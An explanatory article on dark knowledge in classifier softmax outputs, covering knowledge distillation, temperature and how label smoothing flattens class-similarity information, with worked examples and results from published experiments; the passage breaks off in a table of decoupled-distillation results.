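# Dark knowledge in softmax outputs and how label smoothing erases similarity between classes

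## Background: softmax outputs, distillation and label smoothing

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, fox, dog or rabbit. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and they output a list of probabilities, one for each class, that add up to 1. A well-trained network usually gives nearly all of the probability to a single class. The probabilities it gives to the incorrect classes are its secondary probabilities. They are tiny but rarely equal. For a photograph of a cat, the probability of fox may be ten thousand times that of rabbit. Researchers use the term dark knowledge for the information in their relative sizes, which they take to reflect how closely the classes resemble each other.

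Knowledge distillation uses that information by training one network, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher, including the secondary probabilities. Label smoothing slightly changes the targets that a network learns from. It can remove much of the information about class similarity from the network's outputs while leaving accuracy almost unchanged.

### One image through a classifier

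Take a photograph of a cat and a network with K = 4 classes. Layer by layer, the network turns the pixels into lists of numbers that describe the picture. The last of these lists, the output of the penultimate layer, is the feature vector x. The final layer holds one weight vector for each class, w_k for class k. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, call w_k the template of its class. The network compares x with each template by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products:

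z_k = x · w_k

The result, z_k, is the logit of class k, a raw score that can be any positive or negative number. (A constant 1 at the end of x lets w_k include a bias, a fixed bonus or handicap for the class.) The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to 1. The ratio of two probabilities, p_i / p_j, equals exp(z_i − z_j), so adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities.

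Suppose the logits for cat, fox, dog and rabbit are 14.3, 9.2, 4.4 and 0. Softmax gives cat a probability of 0.994, fox 0.006, dog about 5 in 100,000 and rabbit about 6 in 10 million.

To train such a network, engineers need a target for each picture and a measure of how far the output lies from it. The usual target is a hard label y, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The usual measure is cross-entropy:

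H(y, p) = −Σ_k y_k log p_k

With a hard label, all terms but one are zero, so the loss for the cat picture is −log 0.994, or about 0.006. The loss depends only on the probability of cat, so it would be the same if the remaining 0.006 of probability were all on rabbit.

Training lowers the average loss in many small steps. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is p_k − y_k, so a step raises the cat logit and lowers each of the others in proportion to its current probability. The fox logit still falls perceptibly, but the rabbit logit, with a probability of 6 in 10 million, hardly changes.

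### Temperature and the distillation loss

Large networks, and averages over several networks, tend to predict well but cost too much to run for many users. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, proposed to train a small student on the large model's outputs. Ordinary softmax probabilities make poor targets for this, because a student that confused the order of dog and rabbit in the example would pay almost nothing for the mistake. Their answer was a temperature T, a number that divides the logits before the softmax:

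p_k(T) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A higher T keeps the classes in the same order but brings their probabilities closer together, because the ratio between any two becomes the T-th root of its value at T = 1. At T = 4 the logits of the cat picture give 0.72, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.02. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figures to illustrate a teacher's output for a cat. Fox is now ten times as probable as rabbit, down from ten thousand times at T = 1, and all three wrong classes have probabilities large enough to affect a loss. Temperature adds no information, though, so wrong classes with equal logits have equal probabilities at every T.

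The distillation loss is a weighted sum. Write t(T) for the teacher's probabilities at temperature T, p(T) for the student's at the same temperature, and p for the student's at T = 1:

L = (1 − β) H(y, p) + β T² H(t(T), p(T))

H(y, p) is the hard-label term, which trains the student to predict the correct answers. H(t(T), p(T)) is the teacher-matching term, and β, between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the hard-label term. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

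The factor T² is there to keep that balance steady. If z_k is the student's logit and v_k the teacher's, the slope of the teacher-matching term with respect to z_k is

(1/T) × (p_k(T) − t_k(T))

One factor of 1/T in the slope comes from dividing the logits by T. The other comes from the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities. At high temperature all probabilities approach 1/K, and this difference shrinks to about (z_k − v_k)/(KT), provided each network's logits average zero. The whole slope is therefore about (z_k − v_k)/(KT²). Raising T from 5 to 20 would weaken the teacher's influence roughly sixteenfold, while the hard-label term, always computed at T = 1, would keep its full strength. Multiplying the soft-target term by T² corrects for this. The same approximation shows that distillation at high temperature amounts to matching the logits by least squares, which Rich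 Caruana and collaborators had already done to compress models.

Müller and colleagues leave T² out of the loss, so changing the temperature also shifts the balance between the terms unless β = 1. Fang and colleagues measure how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's with the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the cross-entropy. For a fixed teacher the two measures differ by a constant, so the student's training steps are the same.

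### Label smoothing

Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues introduced label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), a paper mainly about the design of an image network at Google. Softmax never produces an exact 1, so a network can only approach a hard label by continually widening the gap between the correct logit and the rest. They warned that the network may overfit, fitting its training pictures at the expense of new ones. They also expected large gaps between logits to make the network slow to adapt, because the slope of the loss with respect to any logit never exceeds 1 in size. Their intuitive explanation was that the model becomes "too confident about its predictions".

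Their remedy mixes the hard label with a uniform distribution, in a proportion α:

y_k (1 − α) + α/K

With K = 4 and α = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.9 + 0.025 = 0.925 and each wrong class gets 0.025. The target for the cat picture changes from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0.925, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025). This is the average label that would result from replacing the true label one time in ten with a class drawn at random from all four, including cat.

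Cross-entropy with this target splits into two parts:

(1 − α) H(y, p) + α H(u, p)

where u gives 1/K to every class. H(u, p) grows without limit as any class's probability goes to zero, and this is what curbs overconfidence. The logits 14.3, 9.2, 4.4 and 0 had a loss of 0.006 under the hard label. Under the smoothed label the loss is about 0.74, with the largest contribution from rabbit, the class that the network all but ruled out. The lowest loss attainable with this target is about 0.35, and the network reaches it when its output equals (0.925, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025), a pressure that also makes the features of an image about equally distant from every wrong template.

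Label smoothing improved accuracy modestly. Szegedy and colleagues used α = 0.1 with 1,000 classes, so the correct class had a target of 0.9001 and each wrong class 0.0001. The network's first choice was wrong for 22.8% of test pictures, down from 23.1%, and the correct class was missing from its first five choices for 6.1%, down from 6.3%. The method required little extra computation, however, and it spread to speech recognition and machine translation as well as image classification. *MaxSup* (2025), which tries to improve on label smoothing, still starts from the same formula and gives the same purpose, reducing overconfidence.

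*Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compares two versions of one network, trained with and without label smoothing, by measuring the gap between the highest logit and the average of the others on images outside the training set. With smoothing, the gaps cluster around 9.1, the value that the smoothed target implies for 1,000 classes, and fewer of them are extreme.

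Papers define the smoothing parameter differently, so its values can't be compared without checking the formula. *Bag of Tricks* and *Bag of Freebies for Training Object Detection Neural Networks* (2019) give the correct class 1 − ε and spread ε over only the K − 1 wrong classes, though both credit the idea to Szegedy and colleagues. With four classes and ε = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.9 and each wrong class gets 0.033. *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) shows that spreading a share α over all K classes is equivalent to spreading α(K − 1)/K over the wrong ones. An α of 0.1 therefore corresponds to an ε of 0.075 for four classes and 0.0999 for a thousand, where the difference hardly matters.

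### Two kinds of soft target

A smoothed label and a teacher's output are both soft targets, because neither puts all the probability on one class. Here is how they compare for the cat picture.

| Target | cat | fox | dog | rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothed label, α = 0.1 | 0.925 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Teacher, T = 1 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.00005 | 0.0000006 |
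| Teacher, T = 4 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The smoothed label is the same for every cat in the training set and gives fox and rabbit equal probability, whereas a teacher's output distinguishes fox from rabbit and can vary from one cat to the next. For example, the teacher may assign rabbit a higher probability for a white cat curled up in grass than for a ginger one.

It is unclear how much this difference helps a student. Some of the benefit of distillation may come just from having softer targets, and Fang and colleagues describe distillation as acting in part like label smoothing that adapts to each example. Müller and colleagues note that smoothing needs no teacher, so distillation is worth the extra work only if the student ends up better than one trained on smoothed labels.

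Engineers have also combined distillation with label smoothing. *Bag of Tricks* used a teacher trained with label smoothing to distill three students at T = 20. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, rose from 78.31% to 78.67% for a student that shared the teacher's design. It fell from 78.40% to 78.26% for a second design and from 72.93% to 71.97% for a third. The paper attributes the two losses to the teacher coming from a different family of networks than those students. It did not compare this teacher with one trained on hard labels, so it is unclear whether smoothing affected the results.

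### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from five labelled image datasets. *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) provides 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes two datasets, each with 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, including cat, dog, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses of five. The aquatic mammals superclass, for example, contains beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale.

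The superclasses are a convenient but rough external standard for which classes should look alike. They group classes more by meaning than by appearance. For example, bus and bicycle share a superclass, while tractor is in a different one.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) documents the commonly used version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training photographs. The classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, and 120 of them are dog breeds, which makes ImageNet a natural place to look for similarity between classes. CUB-200-2011 covers a narrower range of classes, with 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird. Caltech, which hosts CUB, warns that some of its photographs are also in ImageNet, so a network first trained on ImageNet may have been trained on CUB test pictures.

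### Where the pattern could come from

The hard labels in these datasets carry no information about similarity between classes. The label for a cat has the same zero for fox as for rabbit, and ordinary training on CIFAR-100 does not use the superclasses. Yet networks trained on hard labels assign unequal probabilities to the wrong classes. This pattern may come from the images, since cats look more like foxes than like rabbits, in which case any accurate network should show much the same pattern. It could also come from the design of a particular network or its random starting weights. Hinton and colleagues noted that very negative logits might be mostly noise, since training on hard labels hardly constrains them. The training method may also matter. If a change to the targets as small as label smoothing can flatten the pattern without reducing accuracy, then accuracy alone does not determine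 the pattern.

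## What dark knowledge is said to contain

The term dark knowledge comes from a lecture Geoffrey Hinton gave in Chicago in October 2014. In the lecture slides, titled *Dark knowledge*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean argued that a large network trained on handwritten digits learns how similar the digits are to one another, even though its training rewards only correct answers. They illustrated the idea in their 2015 paper on distillation with a picture of a BMW. A network is very unlikely to mistake the car for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

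Their other example comes from MNIST, where a good network is almost always right and almost certain. It may give one handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. The ratio of these tiny probabilities differs between the images, a thousand to one in favour of 3 for the first and of 7 for the second, even though both have the same label and the network classifies both correctly. Hinton and colleagues concluded that the first 2 looks like a 3 and the second like a 7.

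"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" draws a modest conclusion from its BMW example and a bolder one from its digits example. The modest conclusion is that the relative probabilities of the wrong answers reveal a lot about how a model tends to generalise. This is nearly true by definition, because the probabilities are the model's own predictions. The bolder conclusion is that they define "a rich similarity structure over the data", which is a claim about the images. A network that consistently rated BMWs closer to carrots than to garbage trucks would fit the modest conclusion but contradict the bolder one, so checking the bolder one requires a measure of similarity from outside the network.

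### Temperature and the order of the wrong classes

The lecture's main example is a picture of a dog with four possible classes. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, gives dog 0.9, cat 0.1, cow 10⁻⁶ and car 10⁻⁹. The slide also shows a softened version of these outputs, with dog at 0.3, cat at 0.2, cow at 0.05 and car at 0.005.

The softened values are only illustrative. They add up to 0.555, and no single temperature produces their ratios. Cow is ten times as probable as car, which would take T = 3, while the ratio of dog to cat would take a T of about 5.4. These are the exact values at three temperatures:

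| Temperature | dog | cat | cow | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| T = 5 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.037 | 0.009 |
| T = 20 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The fifth roots of the probabilities at T = 1 are 0.979, 0.631, 0.063 and 0.016, and dividing each by their sum, 1.689, gives the row for T = 5.

A higher temperature makes an existing order among the classes easier to see but cannot create one. As with the cat picture, it only shrinks the ratios between the probabilities. Cow is 1,000 times as probable as car at T = 1, four times as probable at T = 5 and 1.4 times as probable at T = 20.

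Temperature changes how much the order of the classes affects a student. If a student matched the ensemble perfectly except that it swapped the probabilities of cow and car, its loss would be higher by about 7 millionths at T = 1. At T = 5 the increase would be 0.039, more than 5,000 times as much, even before multiplying by the factor T² in the distillation loss. But a higher temperature would equally magnify a meaningless difference, such as car ending up above cow through some accident of training.

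### Class-level and image-level similarity

The BMW and the two 2s illustrate different claims, which discussions of dark knowledge often run together. Adelöw, Gamba and Maki (2025), in *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification*, separated them with a simple decomposition. Let x now stand for an image, k for its correct class and f(x) for the network's list of output probabilities. Then

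f(x) = μ_k + δ(x)

where μ_k is the average output over all images of class k, and δ(x) is whatever is left over for this particular image. The fox entry of μ_cat, for example, is the average probability of fox over all cats. The entries of μ_k for the wrong classes make up class-level similarity. The corresponding entries of δ(x) make up image-level similarity, and their average over all images of the class is zero.

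The BMW example concerns μ, because it doesn't depend on which BMW is in the picture. The two 2s concern δ, because they belong to the same class and so share μ. If half of all 2s were like the first and half like the second, 3 and 7 would have the same average probability, about 5 × 10⁻⁷, and all the information that interested Hinton and colleagues would be in δ. Their slides show three more cases: a 2 that resembles a 1 and little else, one that resembles 0, 3, 7 and 8, and one that resembles 4 and 7.

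The dog example is harder to categorize because a single output always contains both class-level and image-specific information, which only an average over many dogs could separate. But one would expect dogs in general to rank cat above cow and cow above car, so it works best as a class-level example. Fang and colleagues' cat example describes a single image, which they take to resemble a fox more than a dog or a rabbit.

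Class-level similarity also takes less space to store than image-level similarity. For CIFAR-100, it fits in a table of 100 rows, which can then replace the teacher, while image-level similarity needs a row for each of the 50,000 training images.

A few ambiguous images can dominate an average of probabilities. Suppose a model assigns fox a probability of 0.001 for each of 100 pictures of cats. It assigns ship one in a million for 99 of them, but 0.5 for the last, in which the cat is sitting on a boat. The average is then 0.005 for ship and 0.001 for fox, so ship appears closer to cat, although 99 of the 100 outputs rank fox higher. Averaging the logits instead would put fox first.

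Adelöw and colleagues computed both parts for a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, trained on CIFAR-10. The class averages grouped the animals together, and bird with airplane. They also plotted the size of δ for individual images and took it as confirmation that image-level information emerges in training. This is weak evidence, since δ differs from zero whenever two images of a class get different outputs, even if the differences are random. In general, image-level similarity has less support than class-level similarity. Hinton and colleagues showed a handful of digits for which the similarities look right, but did not measure how often such readings hold.

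### Which classes group together

The evidence for class-level similarity is better. Hinton and colleagues found some of it while designing specialist networks to add to their main network for JFT, an internal Google dataset of 100 million images with 15,000 labels. Each specialist was to be trained on classes that the main network tended to confuse. To find such classes, they computed the covariance of the main network's predictions, a table with a positive entry wherever the probabilities of two classes tend to rise and fall together from image to image. Each column lists one class's covariance with every class. They then grouped the columns with K-means, a standard clustering method.

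One group contained bridge, cable-stayed bridge, suspension bridge, viaduct and chimney. Another contained the Toyota Corolla E100, Opel Signum, Opel Astra and Mazda Familia, and a third contained tea parties, Easter, bridal showers and baby showers. The procedure did not use the true labels, and several clustering methods gave similar results. Hinton and colleagues judged the groups by eye and published only a few of them. The network's first choice was right for only 25% of test images, so many of its wrong classes must have had substantial probabilities. The JFT results therefore show structure among classes that the network confuses, but reveal little about probabilities as small as one in a million.

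Tang, Shivanna and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation*, used the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 as an outside standard for similarity between classes. They trained a ResNet-56 on the 100 ordinary classes and ran 10,000 images through it. For every pair of classes, they calculated the correlation between the two probabilities across the images. They plotted the results as a 100-by-100 map with the five members of each superclass side by side, so correlations within superclasses should appear as 20 bright blocks along the diagonal. The blocks were clear at T = 10 but not visible at T = 3.

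The information was already in the outputs at T = 3, even though the map was blank, because raising the temperature cannot add any. The map was probably blank because the correct class had a much higher probability than the rest. If every output were a perfect hard label, the correlation between any two of 100 equally common classes would be about −0.01, whether or not they shared a superclass. At T = 3 the outputs are probably so close to hard labels that the secondary probabilities have little effect on the correlation, while at T = 10 those probabilities are large enough to show up in the map.

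Tang and colleagues found similar blocks in the network's weights. They measured the angle between every pair of class templates in the final layer, and templates from the same superclass pointed in similar directions. Because this measurement doesn't use the network's outputs, the blocks are unlikely to be a product of the chosen temperature.

Neither the JFT groups nor the correlation maps separate μ from δ. The covariance of two classes over all images is a sum of two parts:

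Cov(f_i, f_j) = Cov(μ_i, μ_j) + average of δ_i δ_j

Here f_i, μ_i and δ_i are the entries for class i. The first part is large if the same classes have high averages for both i and j. The second is large if individual images that look unusually like i also look unusually like j. Either part could produce a block. The result is one number for each pair of classes, so it can't show what a particular image resembles.

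A third comparison used a second network as the standard. In *What Do Students Learn?*, Kang and Kim (2026) averaged the outputs of a large teacher, a ResNet-152, over the CIFAR-100 test images of each class. They also counted how often a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher misclassified images of each class as each of the other classes. They then compared the teacher's averages with the smaller network's mistakes in three ways, leaving out the correct answers.

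| Measure | Result | Value for identical patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, averaged over classes | 0.76 | 1 |
| Pearson correlation over the whole table | 0.85 | 1 |
| Jaccard similarity, averaged over classes | 0.38 | 1 |

The Jaccard similarity is the sum of the smaller of the two values for each wrong class, divided by the sum of the larger values. It is lower than the cosine partly because it also depends on differences in the values' total. If the teacher's values had the same pattern as the smaller network's but were half the size, the Jaccard similarity would be 0.5, while the cosine would still be 1.

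Kang and Kim suspected that similarity between classes is a property of the dataset and does not depend on the teacher, and their result supports this. The smaller network never had access to the teacher's outputs, so it can't have copied them. However, both networks are ResNets, so some of the agreement may come from their shared design. The comparison is also coarse. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images for each class, and a ResNet-18 gets roughly a quarter of them wrong. That leaves about 25 mistakes to spread over 99 wrong classes, so most entries in its table must be zero. As in the example of the imaginary cats, the teacher's averages depend mostly on its least certain images. The two networks therefore share a short list of likely mistakes for each class, and we don't know whether they would agree on the order of the classes they almost never choose.

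### Why a tree is a poor fit

Superclasses form a simple tree. Engineers have tried arranging labels in such a tree and training the network to predict every label on the way to the root, such as dog, mammal and animal. In the lecture, Hinton and colleagues acknowledged that this helps, but much less than soft targets from a good model, and added that "visual similarity cannot be modeled well by any tree."

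The slides contain no argument for this, but one follows from how trees work. In a tree, the similarity of two classes depends on where their branches meet. With three classes, two join first and the third joins both at the same point, so it must be equally similar to both. In the averages that Adelöw and colleagues computed, for example, bird is similar to airplane, perhaps because both often appear against the sky, and also to the other animals, such as cat. A tree that joins bird to airplane first must make cat as similar to airplane as to bird, and one that joins bird to cat first must make airplane as similar to cat as to bird.

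A tree of classes also gives every 2 the same neighbours, so it cannot represent that one 2 looks like a 3 and another looks like a 7. This may be the more serious limitation, because a crude tree may lose little information about similarity between classes that is useful to a student. Tang and colleagues built one set of soft targets from the CIFAR-100 superclasses and another from the teacher's class templates, and students trained on the two sets differed in accuracy by only 0.16 percentage points.

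### Noise in the smallest probabilities

The main doubt about dark knowledge concerns the classes with the lowest probabilities. A dog picture's hard label gives cow and car the same target, zero, so the network must learn their order from other pictures. Training on pictures of cows and cars shapes the template for each class. A dog's features have more in common with a cow's than with a car's, so their dot product with the cow template is larger.

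An order that arises indirectly like this may be imprecise. Because the car has a probability of only 10⁻⁹, training on this picture hardly changes its logit, so whatever the random starting weights contributed to it can remain. Hinton and colleagues suspected this noise in very negative logits. They also thought that these logits might contain useful information about what the large model had learned, and they treated which effect is stronger as a question for experiments.

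Averaging several networks should reduce the noise. The dog's probabilities came from an ensemble that averages its members' logits. If the random parts of those logits are independent, averaging ten networks shrinks them to about a third of their size in one network. Tang and colleagues drew their maps from a single network, so averaging did not reduce the noise in them.

Most experiments on this question remove the least probable classes or give them less weight, then measure the student's accuracy. On MNIST, Hinton and colleagues found that a very small student did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4, which give very negative logits little weight, whereas larger students did about equally well at any temperature above 8. They took this as a strong sign that ignoring those logits can help a student that is too small to capture all of the teacher's knowledge.

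Tang and colleagues went further, calling the probabilities of all but a few wrong classes random noise. When they kept only the ten largest probabilities for each image, the blocks in the correlation map remained and the background became cleaner. They then trained students on targets that kept the teacher's k largest probabilities and spread the remainder evenly over the other classes. Accuracy rose from 75.94% to 76.17% on CIFAR-100 and from 77.49% to 77.85% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 gain is no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The best k on ImageNet was 500 of the 1,000 classes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a few classes matter.

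Huang, Song and colleagues (2025) made a similar argument in *DeepKD*. Their teacher gave the correct class a probability above 0.99 for more than 92% of images. They argued that for an image of a cat, the probability of a similar class such as tiger helps the student, while that of a distant class such as airplane adds noise. Their method starts by comparing student and teacher on only 5% of the classes, the wrong ones that the teacher rates highest. The number then rises to a fixed level, between 55 and 60 of the 100 classes in their CIFAR-100 tests. Adding this to their other changes raised accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points for each of four distillation methods. Late in training, however, they include all the classes, which they would have no reason to do if the distant ones contained only noise.

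Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, found evidence against the objection. They trained five students of different sizes on CIFAR-100 from one teacher, without using the hard labels. One version trained each student to match the teacher's logits by least squares, so an error in the logit of the least likely class counted as much as the same error in any other. This gave the best accuracy for four students and tied for the best for the fifth. The smallest student reached 75.54%, compared with 74.24% at T = 3 and 72.90% at T = 1. If the very negative logits were mostly noise, giving them full weight should have lowered accuracy, especially for the smallest student. However, even that student was a modern image network, much less limited than the tiny one that Hinton and colleagues used for MNIST.

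When some of the training labels were wrong, Kim and colleagues found the reverse. A low temperature worked better than direct matching, presumably because a student that reproduces every logit also reproduces what the teacher learned from the wrong labels.

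## Whether class similarity is what helps a student

A teacher's outputs contain information about class similarity, and learning from them usually makes students more accurate. The similarity may not be the reason, because the outputs also differ from hard labels in other ways. They are softer, which discourages the student from driving its logits far apart. Their probability for the correct class also varies from image to image, which separates easy images from hard ones. To measure what similarity contributes, researchers have to remove, scramble or isolate it, then train a student on the result.

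### Leaving digits out of training

Hinton and colleagues ran early tests of this kind on MNIST. Their teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units. They regularised it heavily and trained it on digits shifted by up to two pixels, and it made 67 errors on the 10,000 test digits. A smaller network with 800 units per layer made 146 errors when trained without regularisation on hard labels alone. When it was also trained to match the teacher's outputs at T = 20, it made 74. The student saw no shifted digits in training, so it probably learned some of what the teacher had learned from them through the soft targets.

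The student closed about 90% of the gap, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity, because the student's targets were softer as well as more informative. A second experiment comes closer, in which Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student then made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its bias for 3 was much too low. After they raised that bias by 3.5, it made 109 errors and classified 98.6% of the 3s correctly, missing only 14.

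Hard labels could not have produced this result. With no 3s in the training set, the target for class 3 is zero for every image, so the slope for its logit is p₃. This is always positive, so every training step lowers the logit. Label smoothing would fail too, because its target for 3 is the same α/K for every image. But the teacher's targets give a higher probability of 3 to a 2 or an 8 that looks like a 3 than to one that doesn't. The student can learn which features belong to a 3 from many such differences.

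In a more extreme version, the student trained only on 7s and 8s. Its error rate on all ten digits was 47.3%, but fell to 13.2% after Hinton and colleagues lowered the biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6. A network trained on hard labels for the same images would have no basis for telling apart the other eight digits, which make up about four fifths of the test set.

Hinton and colleagues chose both bias corrections to give the best results on the test set, so the corrected figures are somewhat inflated. But changing a bias only makes a class more or less likely for all images alike, so it can't teach the student what a 3 looks like. The experiments are strong evidence that a student can learn about classes from secondary probabilities, but they don't show how much this matters in ordinary distillation, where the student trains on thousands of labelled 3s.

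### Scrambling the wrong classes

Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, considered whether distillation works by giving more weight to images on which the teacher is confident, which would require no information about class similarity. They trained students with the same design as their teachers, and on CIFAR-100 the students were usually more accurate than the teachers. To find out why, they separated the slope of the distillation loss for the correct class, c, from the slopes for the wrong classes. At T = 1 the correct-class slope is p_c − t_c, where p is the student's output and t the teacher's. A hard label would replace t_c with 1, which makes almost no difference if the teacher is nearly certain. If the teacher is less sure, the slope is usually smaller, so the image has less influence on training.

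The correct-class slope only loosely matches a weight on the hard label. Suppose the teacher gives the correct class 0.9 and the student already gives it 0.95. The distillation slope is 0.95 − 0.9 = +0.05, so training lowers the student's logit for that class. A hard label with a weight of 0.9 has a slope of 0.9 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.045, so training raises the logit. Weighting a hard label never lowers the correct-class logit, even when the student is more confident than its teacher.

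Furlanello and colleagues tested the idea with two controls:

- CWTM (confidence weighted by teacher max) trains on hard labels and multiplies each image's loss by the teacher's highest probability. It uses none of the other probabilities.
- DKPP (dark knowledge with permuted predictions) leaves the teacher's highest probability in place and shuffles the rest at random among the other classes. For the cat picture, rabbit might receive fox's probability. The target is exactly as soft as before but no longer shows which classes resemble a cat.

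These are the CIFAR-100 error rates, in per cent, for four sizes of DenseNet, an image network with many connections between layers. The teacher is the same network trained on hard labels, so its error rate is also the baseline.

| Network | Teacher | Intact outputs | CWTM | DKPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.42 | 17.43 |
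| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 17.16 | 16.84 |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 17.12 | 16.34 |

Intact outputs lowered the error by an average of 0.99 points, DKPP by 0.38 and CWTM by 0.11. Furlanello and colleagues count three improvements out of four for CWTM, though one is a tie. They concluded that distillation does more than pass on information about each wrong class, because scrambled outputs still helped every network. But scrambling also removed more than half of the average gain. The differences are also small compared with the noise. When they trained the smallest student again from another random start, its error was 17.61% instead of 16.95%, a bigger change than DKPP made for any network.

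Scrambling might also do harm of its own, since a shuffled target makes cats look similar to arbitrary classes. This harm should mostly average out if each image gets a new shuffle each time it appears. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the average loss over many shuffles is the same as if the wrong classes shared the remaining probability equally.

*Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation* (Gu, Wu and Tresp, 2020) repeated both controls on CIFAR-10 with students smaller than their teacher, averaging results over five runs. A student with eight convolutional layers reached 86.86% accuracy with hard labels, 87.73% with scrambled outputs and 88.48% with intact ones. A six-layer student reached 85.18%, 86.30% and 86.55%, and the last two figures are too close to tell apart reliably.

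They also tested whether CWTM has to weight each image by the teacher's confidence on that image. The eight-layer student reached 87.03% with those weights, 87.41% with the same weights shuffled among images, and 87.22% with random weights. The six-layer student also did no worse with shuffled weights. The small benefit of CWTM therefore has little to do with which images the teacher is confident about.

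### Confidence and similarity on their own

Tang and colleagues built artificial teachers to separate the two factors. KD-pt keeps the teacher's probability for the correct class and divides the rest evenly. For the cat picture at T = 4, the target would be 0.72 for cat and 0.093 for each of the other three classes. DKPP's shuffled targets average out to the same values when the teacher is right.

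KD-sim keeps only class-level similarity. It computes the cosine between the correct class's template and every other template in the teacher's final layer. A softmax then turns these cosines into probabilities. Every cat image gets the same target, with more probability on fox than on rabbit.

Tang and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with each kind of target. The table gives the average accuracy over four runs, in per cent.

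| Training targets | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 72.51 | 76.34 |
| Label smoothing | 73.87 | 76.83 |
| KD-sim | 74.30 | 76.95 |
| KD-pt | 75.08 | 77.00 |
| KD-pt and KD-sim mixed equally | 75.24 | 77.17 |
| Full distillation | 75.94 | 77.49 |

KD-sim's targets are soft, so it is fairer to compare it with label smoothing than with hard labels. In that comparison, class-level similarity added 0.43 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.12 on ImageNet. Adding it to KD-pt gave a gain of about 0.16 points on both datasets, but the combination still scored below full distillation, by 0.70 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.32 on ImageNet. Image-level similarity may account for some of this gap, because neither artificial teacher retains it. The gap may also arise because angles between templates are a poor substitute for the teacher's average outputs.

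Tang and colleagues also made an artificial dataset of 50 classes in ten groups, in which they could set the similarity between classes directly. When the classes within a group were unrelated, KD-pt reached 57.05%, full distillation 55.97% and KD-sim 51.90%, compared with 38.45% for hard labels. With a similarity of 0.4 within groups, KD-sim rose to 57.20%, ahead of KD-pt at 56.25% and just below full distillation at 57.70%. Similarity apparently helps more when the classes are related. But KD-sim also improved the student by more than 13 points when the classes were unrelated, so much of its benefit must come from something else, presumably softness.

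Their paper derives how a teacher's order of the wrong classes reaches the student's final layer. At the lowest point of the distillation loss, the slope for every logit is zero. With β as the weight on the teacher-matching term, this means that for each wrong class k

(1 − β) p_k + βT p_k(T) = βT t_k(T)

Both terms on the left increase with the student's logit z_k. A wrong class with a higher probability from the teacher must therefore have a higher logit in the student. The squared distance between the student's features x and the template w_k is

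‖x − w_k‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖w_k‖² − 2z_k

The first term is the same for every class. If the templates are also equally long, a higher logit means a shorter distance, so the features of the cat picture end up nearer to the fox template than to the rabbit template. This ordering is guaranteed only if the student reaches the lowest loss on each image. The derivation also doesn't prove that the ordering makes the student more accurate.

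### The correct class against the wrong ones

Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the KD-pt results. They showed that the divergence between teacher and student is exactly

KL(t ‖ p) = KL(b_t ‖ b_p) + (1 − t_c) KL(t̂ ‖ p̂)

Here b contains two numbers, the probability of the correct class and the total probability of all the others. The hatted terms are the wrong-class probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. For the cat picture at T = 4, b_t is (0.72, 0.28), and t̂ is 0.71 for fox, 0.21 for dog and 0.07 for rabbit.

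They trained students on CIFAR-100 with each part alone, always alongside the hard labels. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Student and teacher | Hard labels | Both parts | Correct-class part | Wrong-class part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8×4 from ResNet32×4 | 72.50 | 73.63 | 68.63 | 74.26 |
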